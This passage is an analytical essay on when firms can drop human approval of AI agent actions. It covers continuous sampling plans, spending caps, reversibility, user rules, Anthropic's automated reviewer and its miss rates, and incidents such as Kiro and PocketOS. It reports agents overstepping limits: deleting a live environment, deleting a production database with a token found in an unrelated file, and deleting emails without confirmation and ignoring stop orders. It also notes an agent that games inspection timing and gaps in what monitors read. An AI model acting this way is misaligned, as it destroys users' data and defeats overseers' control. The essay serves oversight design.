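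The plan also limits the errors that get through. If the reviewer corrects every error in the items they check, the remaining error rate averages p(1 − F) over the long run. With these settings, that average peaks at about 1.1%, when the agent is wrong 2.1% of the time. A worse agent triggers so many more checks that fewer of its errors get through. In simulations, Mayureesawan found the formulas reliable for runs of at least 2,000 items, or four weeks of the larger refunds.

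The calculation assumes perfect inspection. Australia's agriculture department uses plans of this type at the border, for cargo and other arrivals that it considers low-risk. Decrouez and Robinson, in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, assume for that work that inspectors find every violation, but concede that this is unlikely in practice. With a poor refund reviewer, the assumption breaks the plan. If the reviewer catches a share d of errors, the plan responds to an error rate of d·p instead of p, which gives these results:

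| Agent's error rate | Catch rate | Refunds checked | Error rate after checks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 60% | 17% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 13.6% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 60% | 70% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 18% | 4.9% |

With the worst reviewer, an agent that is wrong one time in 20 soon qualifies for sampling and stays on it most of the time. The retailer needs to measure the catch rate before adopting the plan and keep measuring it afterward.

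The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at any time. The refund agent's errors often share a cause, such as a misread date rule, so they may all occur in one week. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a higher one. With i at 100 and f at 10%, the limit rises from 1.1% to 8.2%.

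The worst case is an agent that is always right during full checks and always wrong during sampling. It completes 100 correct refunds, then gets every refund wrong until the reviewer samples one, which on average is the tenth. The reviewer corrects that one, so nine errors in 110 refunds get through. Hryniewicz reports that this case has been described as the work of an "evil demon" trying to outwit the inspector, and critics consider it unrealistic. A milder version could happen by accident if full checks ended just before the Christmas returns began.

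A sudden change for the worse is more likely. If the agent's error rate jumps to 5% during sampling, a perfect reviewer finds the first error after 200 refunds on average, and the agent has made about ten errors by then. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors takes about 1,470 refunds, and the agent has made more than 70 errors by then. This delay is a good reason to restart the count whenever the retailer changes the model, without waiting for the samples to reveal a problem.

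Later variants of Dodge's plan return to full checks less readily or check more items after an error. Under the original rule, every error found in a sample brings back full checks, which disrupts staffing. A 1951 variant continues sampling after the first error and returns to full checks only if another appears among the next k sampled items. If k is 100 and the reviewer finds errors in 0.3% of refunds, about one error in four would bring back full checks. The stages for larger refunds use a similar rule, with an exception for expensive errors. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, develops another variant for processes with unsteady error rates, which also checks the unsampled items around a bad one. This suits agents well because neighbouring refunds may contain the same mistake.

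The retailer shouldn't estimate the agent's error rate by dividing the errors found by the refunds checked. Decrouez and Robinson show that this figure can be biased, because the errors determine when the plan switches between full checks and sampling. The retailer can avoid this bias over a fixed period, such as a month, by counting each refund checked during sampling ten times and each refund checked during full checks once.

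### How people loosen approval in practice

Few people who stop approving an agent's actions base that decision on a calculation. In its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

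Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. Their interruptions support this, but other explanations are possible. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may simply have discovered the setting that turns this off. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Even among experienced users, about 91% of turns ran without an interruption, and the study didn't measure how many errors they missed.

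Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the change in success rate is less certain than the drop in interventions.

Among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One reason Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People are therefore least involved in the work where mistakes may be hardest to notice. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of all the tool calls were irreversible, so a company could require approval for every irreversible call without slowing down much else.

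Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because such rules add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, but the measured catch rates support it. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test, and that people in law, medicine or finance may need as much expertise to check an agent's work as to do it.

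Approval has since become rarer in software. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub, found that the share of agents' accepted code changes in established projects that had no human reviewer rose from 44.3% in May and June 2026 to 54.5% in July and August. Each sample contained fewer than 300 changes, so the size of the increase is uncertain. At the leading AI companies, people already review only a tiny fraction of agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and that staff read about 50 of them. It estimates that people review roughly 0.0001% or less of the agents' activity.

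### Vercel's move to partial review

The best-documented business case comes from Vercel, a web software company. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a shared codebase that receives more than 400 proposed changes a week from people and agents. Every change used to need a person's approval, and the average wait was 29 hours. The company found that reviewers had approved over half of the changes without commenting.

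Vercel had a language model label each change as high or low risk. Changes to payments, security or customer data count as high risk, while changes to styling, tests or documentation count as low. Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the labels had no effect, and staff spent about three weeks improving the model's instructions. In the second, engineers saw the labels and could dispute them. In the third, low-risk changes went through without a human reviewer.

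The company decided beforehand to end the experiment if the revert rate, the share of changes that engineers later undo, rose above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%. It would also end the experiment if emergency rollbacks rose similarly or if engineers' support for it fell away.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| Low-risk changes without human review, later reverted | 0 of 671 |
| Low-risk changes with human review, later reverted | 2 of 513 |
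| Average time to accept a change | Fell from 29 to 10.9 hours |
| Changes each reviewer handled per week | Fell from 13 to about 5 |
| High-risk changes where a reviewer raised a security concern | Rose from 6.3% to 27.2% |

Vercel puts the upper bound on the revert rate for unreviewed changes at 0.6%, while the rule of three gives 0.45%. Either figure is far better evidence than ten clean approvals. But both cover only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo, and a small error in the documentation may go unnoticed for years.

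The two groups in the table are also less comparable than they look. The reviewed changes, which Vercel calls a control group, make up 43% of the low-risk total, the same share that engineers chose to have reviewed. Engineers may have picked the changes they were least sure about. With only two reverts in total, the experiment couldn't have detected a modest difference between the groups.

The classifier is another source of risk. It labelled 92% of security changes as high risk, so up to 8% could have skipped review unless a separate rule protected their files. Still, the one rollback linked to an incident was of a change the classifier had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

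The rise in security concerns suggests that people review better when they have less to review, although nobody ran a controlled comparison. Very quick approvals of high-risk changes fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports a similar change at the customer service software company, where over 19% of code changes now go through without a human reviewer. The pilot covered just over 100 changes, and nobody reverted any of them. By the rule of three, the true revert rate could still have been almost 3%. Intercom's AI-written code normally has a revert rate of about 0.5% or less. Even if skipping review had doubled that to 1%, a pilot of that size would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of producing no reverts.

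Published figures from outside software are less detailed. Ramp's *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI* reports that the company's agents review over a million employee expenses a month and approve three-quarters of the in-policy ones without a person seeing them. When the product launched, FF News quoted a finance manager at Quora who described going from manually reviewing every transaction to reviewing the flagged ones. The product lets a company remove approval by action class, with settings for automatic approval by amount, department or merchant, according to Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*. These accounts show that finance teams are removing approval steps, but they don't include error counts like Vercel's.

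### Legal limits and liability

A company with enough evidence to stop reviewing a class of actions may still have to meet outside obligations, such as audit standards. These standards are often more flexible than managers assume. Vercel kept its certification under SOC 2, a common security standard for software suppliers, and argues that such standards require a consistent, documented process for approving changes but not necessarily a human reviewer. Consulting auditors first, as Intercom did before it expanded automatic approval, reduces the risk of discovering their objections after the change.

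Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For most high-risk systems, the article doesn't require someone to approve each decision, so monitoring may be enough. For remote biometric identification, however, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

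These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

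A decision still falls under Article 22 if the human review is only a formality. European regulators' guidance calls for meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the outcome and who considers the relevant information. If a clerk at the retailer approves account closures in two seconds each, the closures may still legally count as automated decisions. An $80 refund is unlikely to count as significant, but refusing someone credit does count, and closing an account that holds $400 of a customer's money might.

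Removing an approval step doesn't transfer responsibility to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly said customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website. The tribunal awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

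The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a retailer would be unwise to expect a better result. If its agent promises a customer $180 by mistake, the retailer may have to pay, even if the policy allows only $80. The loss L in its calculations should include the cost of honoring such promises. This raises the number of clean cases the retailer needs before the agent can write to customers unsupervised.

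## What takes the place of human approval

When the retailer stops approving a class of refunds, other controls have to prevent, limit or correct the agent's mistakes. Suppose ten of the agent's 20 weekly errors are payments to people who are owed nothing, and the other ten are refusals of valid claims. A control that stopped every wrongful payment would still leave the ten wrongful refusals.

### Spending caps and narrow access

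A spending cap is the simplest substitute for human approval because software can enforce it without judging whether a payment is right. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling payments, gives the example of an agent that pays a company's suppliers. The agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice from an established supplier by itself, but a $50,000 payment to a new supplier needs an employee's approval. That approval covers only the one payment, so the agent's limits stay the same however many payments the employee approves.

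*Mandato* (2026) proposes a signed document that sets limits for each tool. It marks each tool as one that runs freely, needs confirmation or never runs, and it can restrict details such as the amount. It can also cap the total an agent pays over a period. The total matters because valid payments can add up to more than the owner intended, as *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents, points out. For example, a string of $45 refunds would each pass a $50 limit, but a rule that an order's refunds can't exceed what the customer paid would eventually stop them.

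Narrow access rights can rule out some errors. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government cyber agencies, warns against overly broad permissions, such as letting a calendar assistant read everyone's meetings. The refund agent needs only to read orders and return money to the card used to pay for them. If its refund tool can't send money anywhere else, the agent can't pay a stranger, even if it misreads a message.

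Neither control helps a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal spends nothing and needs no special access. Both controls also allow an undeserved $80 refund to the right card. Caps do limit the worst case. A retailer that caps the day's refunds at $10,000 knows the most it can lose to refunds in a day, which it couldn't learn from the agent's average error rate.

### Actions that someone can undo

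An error usually does less harm if the company can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: there must be a full record of it, whoever is undoing the change must already have the power to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change.

A wrong note on a customer's record usually meets all three conditions. A refund fails the last condition once the money arrives, because the retailer can then only ask for it back. An email that discloses another customer's address also fails it, because repayment can't undo the disclosure. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports a case that failed the second condition, in which an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change.

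Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class and only 31 in the class whose effects can be reversed exactly. These are draft ratings. When one of the two reassessed 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, only 75 ratings stayed the same, and most of the others changed to harder to undo.

Restoring a backup can also destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever a colleague had added since the agent's edit. If the refund agent spoils a customer's record on Monday and a clerk adds a new address on Tuesday, restoring Monday's backup erases the new address. Before restoring a backup, the software should check whether anything has changed since the agent's edit.

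Relying on the agent to undo its own changes is also risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area, where they remain reversible until a person accepts them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool damaged a file. The agent saw a summary of its changes after each command and undid some of them in 66 tasks. In 33 of the other 36, the damage remained. On a second set of tasks, the staging area did slightly worse than no approval (harm in 21.2% of tasks against 19.7%), partly because it can't take back a password the agent has already sent.

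Few researchers have worked on reversing an agent's decisions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found methods for doing so in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and methods for undoing payments or deletions that had already taken effect were even rarer.

A delay keeps an action reversible for longer. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This helps only if someone has a reason to look, and a customer doesn't know when the agent is about to refuse them. The retailer could hold each day's refunds until the evening and check a sample before any money leaves. If the sample showed that the agent had misread a date rule, the retailer could stop the whole batch. Drafts are also reversible until a person sends them, but that person still has to approve each one.

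### Standing rules

A company can also set rules in advance for which actions may run. Yan tested such rules in August 2026 with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

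One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
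| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach. They blocked significantly less than approval of each action did, but their difference from automated review could be due to chance once Yan corrects for the number of comparisons. All three groups said they felt in control, so a company can't judge such a system by asking its users.

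The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions came back to them as ordinary requests for approval. Participants blocked only 33% of those. The other 46 actions fell under "allow" or "never" rules, which blocked 67% of them.

When asked, this group approved 67% of the overreach it saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action, and the reason is less clear. Part of it may be that the people most opposed to an action chose "never" and so dropped out of the count. That can't be the whole explanation, because 31 of the 35 chose "ask" for spending money, and 61% of those 31 approved the lounge pass, compared with 32% in the first group. Perhaps a request felt safer to people who had asked to see it. The groups were small, no real money was at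 stake, and Yan doesn't claim to know the cause.

The automated review group had a similar weakness. The model correctly sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them.

For the retailer, "ask a manager about refunds over $500" is therefore just another approval step. "Never refund delivery on late returns" does replace a reviewer's decision, as long as the rule is right in every case it covers. It will stop the errors its author foresaw, but it will also repeat any mistake in its wording. Software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. When Yan had a model sort tools into categories from their descriptions, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. The retailer can avoid this problem by naming its own tools in the rule.

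In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that combined little effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement by predictable software. They also tried five commercial agents, which often made users choose between frequent permission requests and an automated reviewer that they could not inspect or control much.

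### Anthropic's automated reviewer

An automated reviewer is a model that decides at a checkpoint in a person's place. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes automated checks that take the place of human approval. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. Most other actions, such as system commands and web requests, go to a fast filter that either allows or flags each action and is biased towards flagging. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same information before deciding whether to block the action. If it does, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to a person.

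The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful, or the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile text from a web page.

Anthropic's first published results cover 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. However, in 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, adding the slower check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed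 code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The August 2026 results were more favourable. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89.0% of the planted commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. It missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding human review would therefore have raised the catch rate to 89.6%, though more attentive people would presumably have caught more.

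Anthropic also compared automated review with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions with automated review and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

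These figures don't measure how common such harm is across all sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The 2.4% could also be misleadingly low if the safety systems flagged many auto mode sessions for actions that the reviewer then blocked, because those sessions were harmless. Manual approval was often incomplete, since about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some system commands run without a prompt. The result is still some evidence that automated review does better than manual approval as programmers practise it. Anthropic continues to advise people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that a business runs on.

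### What an automated reviewer needs to know

An independent test found much higher miss rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague requests. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying whose. The three automated reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope.

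In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the request nor its tool outputs, so the reviewer couldn't have known it. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help, but adding a sentence that stated the rule reduced misses on the same recorded actions from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rule in the request, none proposed an action outside the permitted scope.

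The rules in this test were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key, but a business has to discover its own. An automated reviewer that doesn't have the norm about loyal customers will approve refusing a customer of eight years on day 33, for the same reason the agent proposed it. The corrections the retailer collected during human review are therefore useful to the automated reviewer too.

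A clear rule also has to take priority over a low estimate of risk. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed limited.

A reviewer may also need to see an action's effects. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file that the command runs. Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that first runs the command in a disposable copy of the project with no network connection. An automated reviewer then reads a short report of what changed, and the software keeps or discards the result.

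Harm occurred in 62.7% of the 102 tasks with a damaging tool when Claude Code used its own reviewer, and in 6.9% when Caper replaced it. The report also reduced the share of harmless tasks that Caper's reviewer blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%, even though these tasks looked identical to the harmful ones. Wu and colleagues designed the tasks so that a reviewer could not tell from the command's text whether it would do damage, so the gain on ordinary work would be smaller.

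### Interruption and audit

A person who watches an agent can stop it partway through a task. Experienced Claude Code users do this more often than new ones. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to stop the agent. Monitoring works for errors that build up, such as a run of refunds to one address, but ten wrongful refusals to ten unrelated customers would not set off an alert.

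The stop button has to cut off the agent's access to its tools. The agent that deleted its user's emails in early 2026 carried on after she told it to stop, as Yan notes.

An audit can find errors that caps, alerts and backups all miss, including wrongful refusals if the sample covers refusals as well as payments. The auditor should check the order, the photo and the customer's history, because a log may record only that an authorised agent made a valid refund. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that logs also look legitimate when an intruder acts through a trusted agent.

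### Refunds, claims and contracts

Most of the evidence on automated reviewers comes from programming, where harmful actions often look harmful. A command that deletes a database is suspicious in itself, and running it on a copy first reveals the damage. But a wrongful refund looks like a rightful one. A trial run of an $80 refund would show the money leaving the account, but not whether the customer was owed it. The same problem arises when an agent rejects a valid insurance claim or accepts a bad contract clause.

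Anthropic's design would need to change for this kind of work. In Claude Code, the user's messages establish what the agent may do. The person who writes to the refund agent is a customer, whose demand for $180 doesn't authorise the agent to pay it, so the retailer's written policy has to establish what the agent may do. The order record, which settles many cases, reaches the agent as the result of a tool call, which Anthropic's reviewer doesn't read. A refund reviewer would have to read it, even though this would remove some protection against hostile text. In tests across several models, Yang and colleagues found that showing the reviewer such results cut misses from 9% to 2% when the rules were explicit, but made no overall improvement when the rules were missing.

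The next table applies error rates from the coding tests to the refund agent's 1,000 weekly decisions. It assumes that the automated reviewer costs almost nothing and sends any decision it would block to a person, whose review costs $2 a case and catches 60% of errors. Real rates for refunds could be quite different.

| Arrangement | Errors missed by the automated reviewer | Correct decisions flagged | Cases a person reads | Errors stopped, of 20 | Net saving per week |
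|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A person reviews everything | – | – | 1,000 | 12 | $400 |
| Codex's reviewer, rules unstated | 92% | 10% | 100 | 1 | About zero |
| Codex's reviewer, rules stated | 26% | 3% | 44 | 9 | $1,690 |
| Claude Code's reviewer, first results | 17% | 0.4% | 21 | 10 | $1,950 |

The automated reviewer and the person together stop almost as many errors as full human review, at a small fraction of the cost, if the written rules are good. Without good rules, the arrangement is worthless, and the retailer would find out only by auditing decisions the automated reviewer had passed.

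An automated reviewer may also share the agent's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an AI agent, with a second agent acting as chief executive and required to approve financial decisions. The second agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. Making the shop agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than adding the second agent. Newer models may be stricter, but a company should still test an automated reviewer on errors its agent has made.

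The two agents were also ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The deal was for 400 pounds at a total of $260, so a spending cap would probably have allowed it. A retailer that signs only a few contracts a month can easily have a person read each one.

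## Failures where approval was missing or removed

An AI agent's public failure may have causes besides the missing approval that people often blame. The company may have given the agent access it didn't need, or kept the only backups where the agent could delete them. In customer service, it may have cut too many staff. An approval step fixes only some of these faults.

### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

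Klarna, a Swedish payments company, handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant in early 2024. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, about two-thirds of the company's chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna reported at the time that customers rated it about as highly as human staff. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality.

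Klarna doesn't appear to have had people approve the assistant's replies before customers saw them, and it would have gained little by doing so. If a reviewer spent four minutes on each conversation, as the retailer's reviewer does on a refund, 2.3 million conversations would take about 153,000 hours a month. That is full-time work for more than 950 people, while Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700. Auditing 1% of the conversations, though, would have taken only about ten people, and they might have noticed problems that satisfaction scores missed, such as polite and accurate replies that didn't resolve the customer's issue.

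Klarna hasn't said what the lower quality cost it, but it did bring people back. Sacra reports that in mid-2025 Siemiatkowski promised human staff for VIP service, with AI handling the easy questions. Klarna also tested flexible staffing, in which workers log in when demand rises, and recruited some of these workers from its own customers.

Klarna didn't scale back the AI, however. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that the assistant's output rose from the work of 700 full-time staff to that of 853 during 2025, and that Siemiatkowski credited it with saving $60 million. Sacra puts the figure at more than 850 for early 2026. These are Klarna's own estimates of the labour it has replaced. They don't measure what share of conversations the assistant now handles or how well it handles them, and the two-thirds figure is from 2024. Klarna added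 people to an AI service that kept growing, so press accounts of a retreat from AI are misleading.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it hadn't properly considered all the business's needs, and kept the jobs.

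The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls should have raised doubts. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so the drop in calls would free that much time only if each call took about 50 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but fewer calls alone could hardly justify them. Approving the bot's answers wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because the dispute was about how much work still reached the staff. The bank needed to spend a few months counting the calls staff still handled before it cut any jobs.

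### Amazon's Kiro incident

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that this caused a 13-hour outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both that account and Amazon's denials.

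Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the outage affected one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon said the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment.

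Kiro asks its user for permission by default, and AWS would normally require a second person to approve such a change. According to the Financial Times (FT), the engineers didn't need that second approval, and the agent had the same permissions as its operator. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. It's still unclear whether the engineer approved Kiro's action or had set Kiro not to ask. One senior AWS employee told the FT that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which makes a careful check unlikely.

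A second engineer would probably have questioned a proposal to delete a live environment. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, but they were reviewing long runs of prompts on projects that weren't their own. A colleague who knew the system and received a single request to delete it should be considerably more likely to question it.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. A narrower role would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment, and if a second person's approval had been required, someone might have stopped the deletion despite the broad role. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand, but it then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so it evidently saw missing approval as part of the problem. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't define "peer" or specify whether the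 rule covers an agent's access.

Weak review of AI-written code is common outside Amazon too. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells code-checking software, so it benefits from the finding.

### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, gives figures for two outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. According to the documents, Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, was partly responsible for this outage. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone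 deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

Amazon lost over 50 times as many orders in the second outage, which is the clearer example of missing approval, but no published account links it to an AI agent. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

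This was presumably the 2 March outage. If so, a person already stood between the AI and the live system. Another approval step would have helped only if the second reviewer knew that the wiki was wrong, because a change based on outdated advice can look reasonable. Correcting the wiki protects everyone who relies on it, whether or not they use AI. Amazon says it fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

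Accounts differ on what else changed. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers must get a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes. Rogelberg (2026), *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon denied this. Amazon also said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false.

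The Business Insider documents describe a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers changing those systems must get two reviewers, record the change in an approval tool and pass automated checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial of the senior sign-off rule. The reset and the denial can both be accurate, because the reset covers any change to those systems, whether or not AI helped write it.

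Amazon's account may still understate AI's role. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting on the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. But a line in a draft isn't the result of an investigation, and the author may have had good reason to remove it.

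The reset makes more sense than the disputed rule. Suppose each lost order cost Amazon only $1 in profit, so the 5 March outage cost $6.3 million. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on a change at $100 an hour, the review costs $100. Preventing one such outage would pay for reviewing 63,000 changes. Some customers will have ordered again later, which lowers the loss. A rule that covered only AI-assisted work would have missed the 5 March change if a person wrote it without AI. It would also have sent many harmless changes to senior engineers, who might soon have stopped reading them closely.

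### PocketOS and the deleted inbox

PocketOS sells software to car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent had run into a password problem during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion destroyed them too. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

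The agent had instructions not to take destructive actions that nobody had requested, but no software required a person to approve the deletion. Whether a reviewer would have stopped it depends on what the request showed. Almost anyone would refuse to delete a live database and its backups, but a reviewer who saw only the volume's ID could easily have made the agent's mistake of assuming that the volume belonged to the test environment. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss even if nobody noticed the error. Crane said that he had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data.

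The inbox deletion in early 2026 shows how little a good reviewer can do without an enforced approval step. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails for deletion and to "confirm before acting" (quoted by Yan). Nothing forced the agent to wait for her approval, and it began deleting emails without it. Yue noticed at once and told it to stop, but it continued until she reached the computer it was running on.

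Yue had used the same setup on a small practice inbox for weeks without trouble, and said afterwards that this had made her overconfident. Her real inbox was much larger. By her account, its size triggered compaction, and the agent's summary of the conversation left out the instruction to confirm. Testing on the small inbox couldn't have revealed this fault, because it appears only in long conversations.

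### A study of 290 reports

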